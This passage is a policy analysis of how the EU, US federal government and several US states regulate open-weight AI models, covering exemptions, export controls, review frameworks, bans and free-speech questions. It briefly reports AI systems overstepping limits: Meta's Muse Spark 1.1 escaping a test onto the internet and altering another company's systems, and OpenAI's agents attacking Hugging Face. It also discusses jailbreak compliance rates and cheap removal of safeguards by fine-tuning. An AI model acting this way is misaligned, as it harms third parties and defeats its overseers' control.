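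The exemption makes providers outside the EU even harder for the authorities to reach. A foreign provider normally has to appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact, but providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to. The Commission can still write to DeepSeek in China, but a fine is only a serious threat to a company that has, or hopes to have, customers or assets in Europe. That threat applies to many of the larger Chinese developers, which sell hosted access abroad, but not to a small group that only uploads files.

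A foreign developer can also try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. Under the guidelines, if another company still builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. The duties then fall on a company that the authorities can find. But it did not train the model and may not know what data it was trained on, so it would struggle to summarise the training content.

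It is too early to tell how strict the Commission will be. Soares reports that researchers and civil-society groups asked it to use its powers confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would be a good use of a small staff, provided the Commission judges capability by tests as well as compute. Otherwise it might overlook a strong open-weight model trained with little compute.

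### The case that the exemption is too wide

The waiver is based on the idea that public weights make a model transparent, which is only partly true. Nobody can tell from the weights how a model was trained or tested for safety, which the waived documentation would describe. A company that builds on an open-source model may therefore know less about its limits than a company that buys access to a closed one. Researchers can run their own tests on the weights, but they may be repeating work the developer has already done.

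The waiver also applies to both a university group and a company worth billions, which could easily afford the documentation. Because the exemption does not require developers to release training data or code, the company can get the legal benefit of openness while withholding what other developers would need to reproduce its work.

The larger complaint from critics who worry about misuse is that a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 can escape every safety duty. The web edition of *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report by Özcan and colleagues, urges the AI Office to prevent a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open-weight models face very little. The compute threshold causes this gap, not the open-source exemption. A closed model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP has no safety duties under Article 55 either. The Commission could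 close the gap by designating individual models, but the exemption makes this harder because the AI Office cannot ask for documentation that the developer never had to write.

### The case that the exemption is too narrow

Open-source developers can object that they lose the exemption when they most need rules adapted to them. Above the threshold, they have the same obligations as closed developers, including monitoring that they cannot do properly. Kapoor and colleagues similarly warned about rules that make developers responsible for uses they cannot see. A cautious developer might therefore keep its model closed, and the public would lose the benefits of an open model even if its risks were small.

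The threshold will also cover more models over time. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In their statement on the final text, they warned that 10^25 FLOP might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. At the speed and price assumed above for gpt-oss, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, which many companies far from the frontier can already afford. The drafters asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

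The ban on payment creates a different problem for small developers. A company that requires customers to buy support may lose the exemption even if it gives away its weights. Developers who keep the exemption must still summarise their training content and write a copyright policy, which is a considerable burden for volunteers, though not for a company like DeepSeek.

Making the definition of open source stricter could also backfire. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), Tori Qiu, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model the choices of a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that fine-tunes it for a specific purpose. A regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and how heavily to penalise models that fall short. The effect of each decision depends on the original model's performance, which may also determine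 whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition does more to change how the first company releases it.

A stricter definition can reduce openness, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the waived duties would cost a developer €2 million, and qualifying for the exemption means giving up €1 million in licence fees. The developer drops its restrictions and saves €1 million. If the regulator also requires the training data, and publishing it would cost the developer another €3 million in lost advantage, the developer keeps its restrictive licence and pays the €2 million to comply. The public gets neither the data nor the open licence. If exclusive access to the model earns €50 million, the developer won't open it under either version of the exemption.

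The paper by Qiu and colleagues is theoretical, so it does not measure how much European developers save through the exemption. Since the exemption waives only the requirements to provide documentation and appoint a representative, the saving is probably too small to determine whether a large company publishes its weights. It may matter more to a small developer choosing between two licences.

The case for reform is stronger for the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could ask open-weight developers to do more before release, such as running worst-case fine-tuning tests and submitting a full risk report several weeks ahead. In return, it could ask for less of the monitoring that they cannot carry out. This would delay some developers relative to competitors who ignore the rules, but the work would be done while developers can still act on the results.

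## US federal policy: closed models reviewed, open models exempt

As of 2026, the White House asks developers of leading closed models to submit them for government review before release, but reportedly exempts developers who publish their weights. It has not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders know the terms only from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed sources. In the EU, by contrast, a model loses its open-source exemption once it is capable enough to pose a systemic risk.

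### Published information in export law

US export rules cover technology as well as goods. A company may need a licence from the Commerce Department to send the design of an advanced chip abroad, or even to show it to a foreign employee in California. But the rules do not apply to published information, which is information made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting a file on a website that anyone can visit counts as publishing it. A developer who uploads weights to Hugging Face therefore needs no export licence, even though people in almost every country can download them.

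The exclusion is much older than open-weight AI. It protects scientific publishing, and it also has a practical basis, because licensing who may receive something is pointless when everybody can have it. But the exclusion is a regulation that Commerce can narrow, as it did in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer produce a gun. Those files remain under export control even when posted online. Commerce could try the same with weights, although they would be just as easy to copy.

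### The Diffusion rule and the Action Plan

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion rule. It limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world and, for the first time, put model weights on the list of controlled technologies. The new entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Published weights were exempt regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

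A laboratory would have needed a licence to send the weights of a very large model to one research institute in Brazil, but could have published them worldwide without one. *The open weight paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. Commerce exempted open models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The exemption had little immediate effect, since Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models then available, was trained with less than half the threshold compute.

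Commerce also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. Such releases can similarly lower the security that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models. The plan argued that they could become global standards in business and research, so the United States needed leading ones of its own. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and proposed giving academics and start-ups better access to computing power. It did not adopt the idea, from NTIA's 2024 report, of setting thresholds in advance for restricting weights.

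### Two measures in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government early access to their models and called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft bill released two days later.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models that were already on the market. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), its directive required a licence before Anthropic could export Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

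It was debatable whether Anthropic had been exporting anything. Its customers send requests to a server and get text back, but never receive the weights. The shutdown was temporary, and Fable was available again in July.

Still, one letter to one company was enough to cut off all users of two models. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the directive apparently would not have covered them, because export law excludes published information. Current export law is strictest on closed models, which are also the easiest to control by other means.

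### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July, officials in Washington began to talk about restricting Chinese open-weight models. They accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", a remark quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

The industry responded with a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted on X. The letter urged lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times. That article counted two dozen signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. A Lawfare article counts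 more than 230 besides the best-known companies, probably because more signed after the letter came out.

The letter's strongest point is about innovation moving overseas. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model, as an article in Just Security argues, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on closed ones. They will build on whatever open models exist, so if American companies stop publishing weights, these users will choose Chinese models, and China's own progress will probably not slow.

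Anthropic declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted controls that depend on a model's risk. His main example was biology. He argued that a sufficiently capable model could help people develop biological weapons from information that is already public, according to *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a November Reuters report in The Straits Times.

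This answers the common defence that a model adds little if its facts are on the internet. A novice may have a hundred relevant papers and still be unable to choose among them or combine them. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments give this idea some support, because the filtered models could use hazardous text that the researchers supplied. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit for novices on its main measure. The trial does not refute Amodei, who was writing about more capable models, but it does mean that he was asking for controls based on a forecast.

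Each side also had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to a model that nobody else can run. Their stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, since the letter objects to premature restrictions and Amodei to indiscriminate ones. They disagree about how much evidence of danger would justify a restriction, and their published statements contain no agreed test for deciding this.

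Dean Ball, who had worked on the Action Plan at the White House, argued against open weights on economic grounds, saying that free models may destroy the incentive to invest in better ones. Truth on the Market replied that he could not claim both that the most advanced models remain valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to build them, because customers who accept a free substitute have decided that the best model is not worth its price. But both claims can be true. A closed model can be worth a great deal for the four to seven months before an open-weight model matches it and still fail to earn back its costs in that time. Whether that happens depends on revenue and training costs, and neither side gives figures for these.

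### The August framework

On 4 August, White House officials presented the review framework to AI companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the most detail, citing several people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. For 30 days before release, officials from several agencies review the model while the developer keeps it in a high-security environment, limits which employees may use it and logs everyone who does. The sources also told Axios that the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release.

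The Wall Street Journal gives a slightly different account in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). It says that the test uses benchmarks to measure cybersecurity and hacking ability, and that the exemption is for open models made by US companies. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption in the same way. It is therefore unclear whether the framework formally exempts Chinese open models or just does not mention them. This hardly matters in practice, because Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models like Kimi K3.

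American developers are less free to refuse the review in practice than on paper. Ramkumar reports that executives thought skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns after release. He expected the framework to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought SpaceX's and Meta's models might fall below the standard for review, even if they were closed.

| Measure | Closed models | Published weights |
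|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Export licence for weights above 10^26 FLOP | Exempt |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Developer decides how to release | Developer decides; the government encourages publication |
| Commerce directive, June 2026 | Licence for any foreign user of two Claude models | Not covered |
| Review framework, August 2026 (as reported) | Voluntary 30-day review of the most capable | Exempt |

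The exemption may not be permanent. At the same meeting, officials told the companies they were considering whether to add open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). By late November there was no sign they had done so. A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the administration's long-standing policy was "strong support" for open-weight models, and Reuters still described them as outside the government's tests.

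Meanwhile, the government asked more of closed-model developers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. Withholding models weakens one of the few public sources of evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the institute needs access to both closed and open models to measure, for instance, how far open models lag behind closed ones.

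A separate voluntary accord may eventually affect some open-weight developers. Its signatories include Nvidia and Meta, which publish weights, along with SpaceX, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed in December to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later. The reported milestones do not distinguish between open and closed models, but they mostly concern how a company supervises its own models and do not require government approval before publication.

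The exemption is hard to judge because the framework is secret. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom-of-information request for it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, because developers could train for the exact hacking tasks if the government published them, but a description of who must submit a model would reveal nothing sensitive. Open-weight developers also need to know what the review involves so they can prepare in case the government extends it to them.

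### MacCarthy's case for equal review

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to review both open and closed models. In his Tech Policy Press article, he agrees with the July letter that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from safety requirements. He attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

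MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet because of an outside tester's misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it for that reason from a review that version 1.1 would need.

His argument on this point is hard to rebut. The government can still have a closed model switched off after release, as the Commerce directive showed, but it can't do that once a model's weights are published. If officials have time to examine only one of two equally capable models before release, they should choose the one whose weights will be published.

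MacCarthy is less convincing when he argues against the view that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless. He says that users can remove a closed model's safeguards too, by fine-tuning or distillation, but the developer of a closed model may notice and close the account. A better answer is that reviewers could assess the open model after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, instead of relying on its safeguards. The result would still apply after publication.

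The exemption leaves out some open-weight models that are behind the frontier but still dangerous in absolute terms. One defence of it is that it seldom matters, because the framework covers only the state of the art and open-weight models are usually several months behind. By the time an open model acquires an ability, officials have probably examined it in a closed model and had time to prepare, which NTIA called a runway. This defence works if "state of the art" describes a fixed level of danger. If the bar rises with each new closed model, an open-weight model can reach a level that worried the government half a year earlier and still fall below the bar. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but by then Mythos 5 was more advanced.

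The review's design is another obstacle, because limiting access to a few employees for 30 days suits a company that develops in private but not a project with volunteers in several countries. A review of open-weight models could instead involve, for example, a confidential test of the finished weights shortly before publication. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes something similar. Leading laboratories would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, and in return they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

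### The House report on Chinese models

The framework leaves the administration without a policy on the most capable open-weight models, which are Chinese. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use these models. The committees compared them with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They expect AI models to be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into products without disclosing its origin.

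*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies studied, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), said they chose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. In August, 60% of the tokens that American users sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures omit copies that companies run on their own machines.

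The two Republican committee chairs made 12 recommendations. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The government had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, in an order that became public in October. The chairs also propose a national open-weight initiative that would offer developers public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

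Uren calls the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" because it warns of problems that ordinary tests might not detect, which could be true of any AI system. A 2025 CAISI study cited by the Manhattan Institute provides better evidence. After common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in that study, so the weakness came from how DeepSeek trained its models, not from publishing the weights. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state planted a backdoor.

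The committees discuss two dangers from Chinese models. A model might harm the American company that uses it, for example by writing insecure code, and a procurement ban would reduce that risk. An attacker might also use a model against somebody else. The committees describe breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restricting what American agencies or contractors may install would not have prevented those breaches.

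The administration has so far favored persuasion over bans. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, another Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure could embarrass companies with reputations to protect, and Anysphere had already told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Disclosure could also embarrass the government, because a federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Weighs 'Name And Shame' Plan For US Firms*.

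### Bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by the Republican representative Gabe Evans, advanced in Congress on 1 September. It would promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. Global Times calls this a double standard. The bill favours American models but would still let Americans download Chinese ones.

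Another House bill, from July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. This power could work against a hosted model, but it would face the same obstacle with published weights as a recall under the EU's AI Act.

The draft Great American AI Act of June comes closest to covering developers of both closed and open models. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models would have to publish a safety plan, disclose what risks they assessed before each release, and hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.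 Because the duties depend on revenue and model power, a company that meets both criteria would apparently have the same duties whether or not it publishes its weights. For three years, the draft would also block state laws on how companies develop such models.

### Whether a ban could work

A ban on open weights could mean forbidding American developers to publish them, or forbidding people to host and use weights that are already public. The government could enforce a publishing ban fairly well, because it would have to watch only a few companies, each with valuable assets in the United States and, until publication, the sole copy of its model. But the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American law does not stop developers from publishing them. A publishing ban would therefore work best against American models, which add the least to the present risk.

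According to another article in Just Security, export controls on American open models would end open access, because developers would have to identify everyone who wanted the weights, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

For models that are already public, MacCarthy wants the government to act through hosting sites and cloud providers. How well this would work depends on what the provider can see:

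- A hosting site knows which files it offers and can delete a banned model. It would also have to find the derivatives, and the Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 of those for Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A list of digital fingerprints would not be enough, because fine-tuning changes the file and therefore its fingerprint.
- A cloud provider that sells access to a particular model knows what it is selling and can stop.
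- A cloud provider that merely rents out processors does not ordinarily know which weights a customer has loaded. To enforce a ban it would have to inspect its customers' work, and companies rent private machines partly to avoid that.

Foreign hosting sites and torrents would remain. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that published weights spread around the world in minutes. For the largest models that is an exaggeration. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second, fast for a home, needs about three hours to download it:

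1.4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 11,200 seconds

GLM-5.3 Flash, stored at half a byte per weight, would take about 21 minutes to download. Either download would finish long before any government could adopt a ban, and anyone who downloads the file can share it.

The Commerce Department has banned foreign software before. In 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus programs in the United States or updating the copies already installed. Antivirus software is of little use without regular updates, so customers soon had to replace it. A downloaded model, however, works without updates or contact with its developer. Commerce can also put a company on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it. Axios reports that officials considered listing Chinese AI developers. Z.ai, which the House committees call by its Chinese name, Zhipu,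 is already on the list, and people can still download its GLM-5.3 model.

MacCarthy answers that imperfect enforcement is no argument against a law. Governments prohibit guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws, and a ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary users would not look for them. Pirated films and abuse images are better comparisons than guns because they can be copied as easily as model weights, while each gun has to be manufactured and smuggled. Enforcement has made those films and images harder to find but has not eliminated them.

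Whether a ban on downloads would be worthwhile depends on whom it deters. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model. Ten are skilled, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each of the other 990 has a one in a million chance. The overall chance of a catastrophe is about 1.1%. Stopping 900 of the unskilled people and none of the skilled ones would reduce it only to about 1.0%, while stopping nine in ten of each group would reduce it to about 0.1%. A ban would probably resemble the first case, because skilled people can find another copy. It would do more against harassment or petty fraud, where the damage grows with the number of people involved and most of them have little skill.

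A ban would also hurt defenders. Under a ban on Chinese models, a law-abiding company could not use GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face did in July. Exceptions for security research would help, but somebody would have to grant them quickly during an attack. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and argues that restrictions threaten innovation and liberty more than open models currently threaten security. It supports this mainly by describing the benefits of openness and does not estimate the damage from misuse.

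MacCarthy wants an agreement with China because offshore servers would undermine a purely American ban. The US could require a safety review of every model, foreign or domestic, before it enters the American market, which would give Chinese companies that sell hosted access a reason to cooperate. Khawam thinks export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule of this kind, meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through foreign data centres. The rule cannot affect weights that are already public, but it may make the next model harder to train.

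### Whether weights are speech

A ban would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts have not decided whether publishing weights is speech. The closest cases are from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it on the internet.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another. Requiring a license to publish the program was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The licensing system was unconstitutional because officials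 had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate recourse to a court. But the court withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger group never ruled, so *Bernstein* is an influential argument but not a binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision stands. The court also said that a program both expresses ideas and does things, and that the government may regulate what the program does if the regulation serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the licensing system met that test, because it sent the case back for a decision under the relaxed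 rules.

Weights fit this reasoning less well than source code. No programmer writes them, and nobody can learn the developer's ideas by reading billions of numbers. They resemble the machine-readable form of a program, whose status the *Bernstein* majority expressly left open. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and others study them to find out how a model works. Developers also make deliberate choices about what a model will say. A court could reasonably accept some of these points and still uphold a narrow restriction because of what the model can do.

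*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, even though the status of weights is unclear. Based on the Supreme Court's older film censorship cases, those protections would be a short deadline for officials, a prompt court decision, and a requirement that the government prove it may forbid the publication. The August framework has a 30-day period, but reportedly no clear definition of the models it covers. That is tolerable in a voluntary arrangement, but if Congress made the same review compulsory for open weights, officials would have much the same discretion that the majority objected to in *Bernstein*.

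A ban limited to Chinese models would raise a different question, because Americans also have a right to receive information from abroad. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, but it relied on the risk that China could collect data about American users. That reasoning could apply to a chatbot hosted in China, but it is much weaker for a downloaded model that runs on an American company's computers and sends nothing back to its developer.

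## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The White House reportedly exempts open models from its review, but three states have passed safety laws that apply to both closed and open-weight models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to assess their models, publish a summary of the results and report serious incidents. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk.

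### SB 1047 and the duty to shut a model down

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, at a cost of more than $100 million at cloud prices. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines this as stopping training and shutting down every copy of the model and its derivatives that the developer controls. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the duty would not have extended to copies of published weights held by other people.

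This limit made the duty possible to meet, but it also meant the duty would have required little for open-weight models. A developer that published its weights would have needed an off switch only for its own servers. The duty would have applied fully only to closed models, which developers can already turn off.

Another provision of the bill covered some copies outside the developer's control. It would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. These companies could then have stopped someone from retraining a published model on a huge scale, but running a copy or removing its refusals takes far less computing power. The smallest cluster covered by the bill could perform 10^20 operations a second, and even at that theoretical maximum it would need more than 11 days to perform 10^26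 operations.

### Fine-tuned copies and harm by strangers

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. A copy fine-tuned with less compute would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take its risks into account. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software would also have been derivatives.

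The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under the literal text, a version whose refusals somebody had removed for a few hundred dollars was neither a new model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the section-by-section summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. It would have mattered less than it seems, because the developer's testing plan had to cover later modifications, including cheap fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

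Under the bill's main prohibition, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Both rules also covered copies outside the developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers could be liable for models they "directly control". That description fits the shutdown duty but is too narrow for these two rules.

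To hold a developer liable for a crime committed with its model, the state's attorney general would have had to show that the developer broke the law, for example by failing to take reasonable care, and that its conduct caused or materially enabled the harm. According to the summary, judges would often have asked whether the criminal could have done the same without the developer's involvement. Fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million and then $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages.

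The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access. A developer could still have prohibited misuse in its licence, as Meta does, but that would not have released it from its own responsibility.

### The objections, the amendments and the veto

Supporters of open models objected that nobody can shut down every copy of a published model, so requiring developers to do so would amount to a ban on publishing. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else might shut down. She also argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models.

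Amendments dealt with part of this by leaving copies beyond the developer's control out of the final definition of a shutdown and by using a $10 million threshold to exempt small firms and hobbyists who fine-tune models from any duties. An earlier version had let developers avoid some duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. LegiPlex's comparison of versions shows that lawmakers softened this standard to "reasonable assurance", and the final bill required reasonable care. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI* reports that lawmakers also replaced a planned state enforcement division with a Board of Frontier Models, with one of its nine seats reserved for the open-source community. Other changes made the bill stricter. A California State Assembly committee proposed removing the early exemption and adding outside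 audits.

The objection about unpredictable uses still applied after the amendments, because the original developer remained responsible for modifications it should have foreseen. This was reasonable where the developer could test for the danger in advance, as OpenAI did a year later when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might. It is harder to defend for methods invented years after release, since a court would have to judge what the developer could have known at the time.

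In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions and ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He did not mention open source.

His objection to the threshold is good because compute is only a rough guide to danger. But the approach he prefers, looking at how people use a model, suits closed models better. A developer who publishes weights does not know in advance who will use them or where, so a rule based on the setting would have to apply to the users.

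### Three laws without a release ban

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law uses the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Newsom had criticised, although the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day need a law as well. Its duties are lighter than the vetoed bill's, and it does not require a shutdown switch or forbid any release.

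New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* explains that the act now identifies large developers by revenue instead of compute. Illinois enacted its own AI safety law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) recount in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

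| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 FLOP | The same | The same |
| Developers with the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Does publishing weights count as deployment? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
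| Exemption for open models | None | None, though academic research at New York colleges is exempt | None in the definitions or main duties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws define deployment in nearly the same words. The copy of SB 53 in the policy database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes uploading the weights. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a developer can share weights with testers before its deployment duties begin. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures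 Act* extends this exception to research. If a model were large enough for the law to cover it, a programme like Meta's for LLaMA might therefore not count as deployment in Illinois, even though LLaMA's weights leaked within a week.

Every developer of a covered model must publish a short transparency report when it deploys the model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. An ordinary model card is enough. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them.

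Illinois also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year, with no financial stake in the company, to check whether they have complied. Developers must publish the audit report, with any necessary redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. New York's final RAISE Act has no such requirement, though earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

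### Duties that survive publication

A developer can meet most of these duties for an open-weight model. Before publishing the weights, it can write the framework, assess the model and prepare the transparency report. Afterward, it can still review the framework each year, keep its records and answer an auditor's questions. The duty to describe how it secures its weights covers only unreleased weights, so publishing a model's weights ends the duty for that model and does not breach it.

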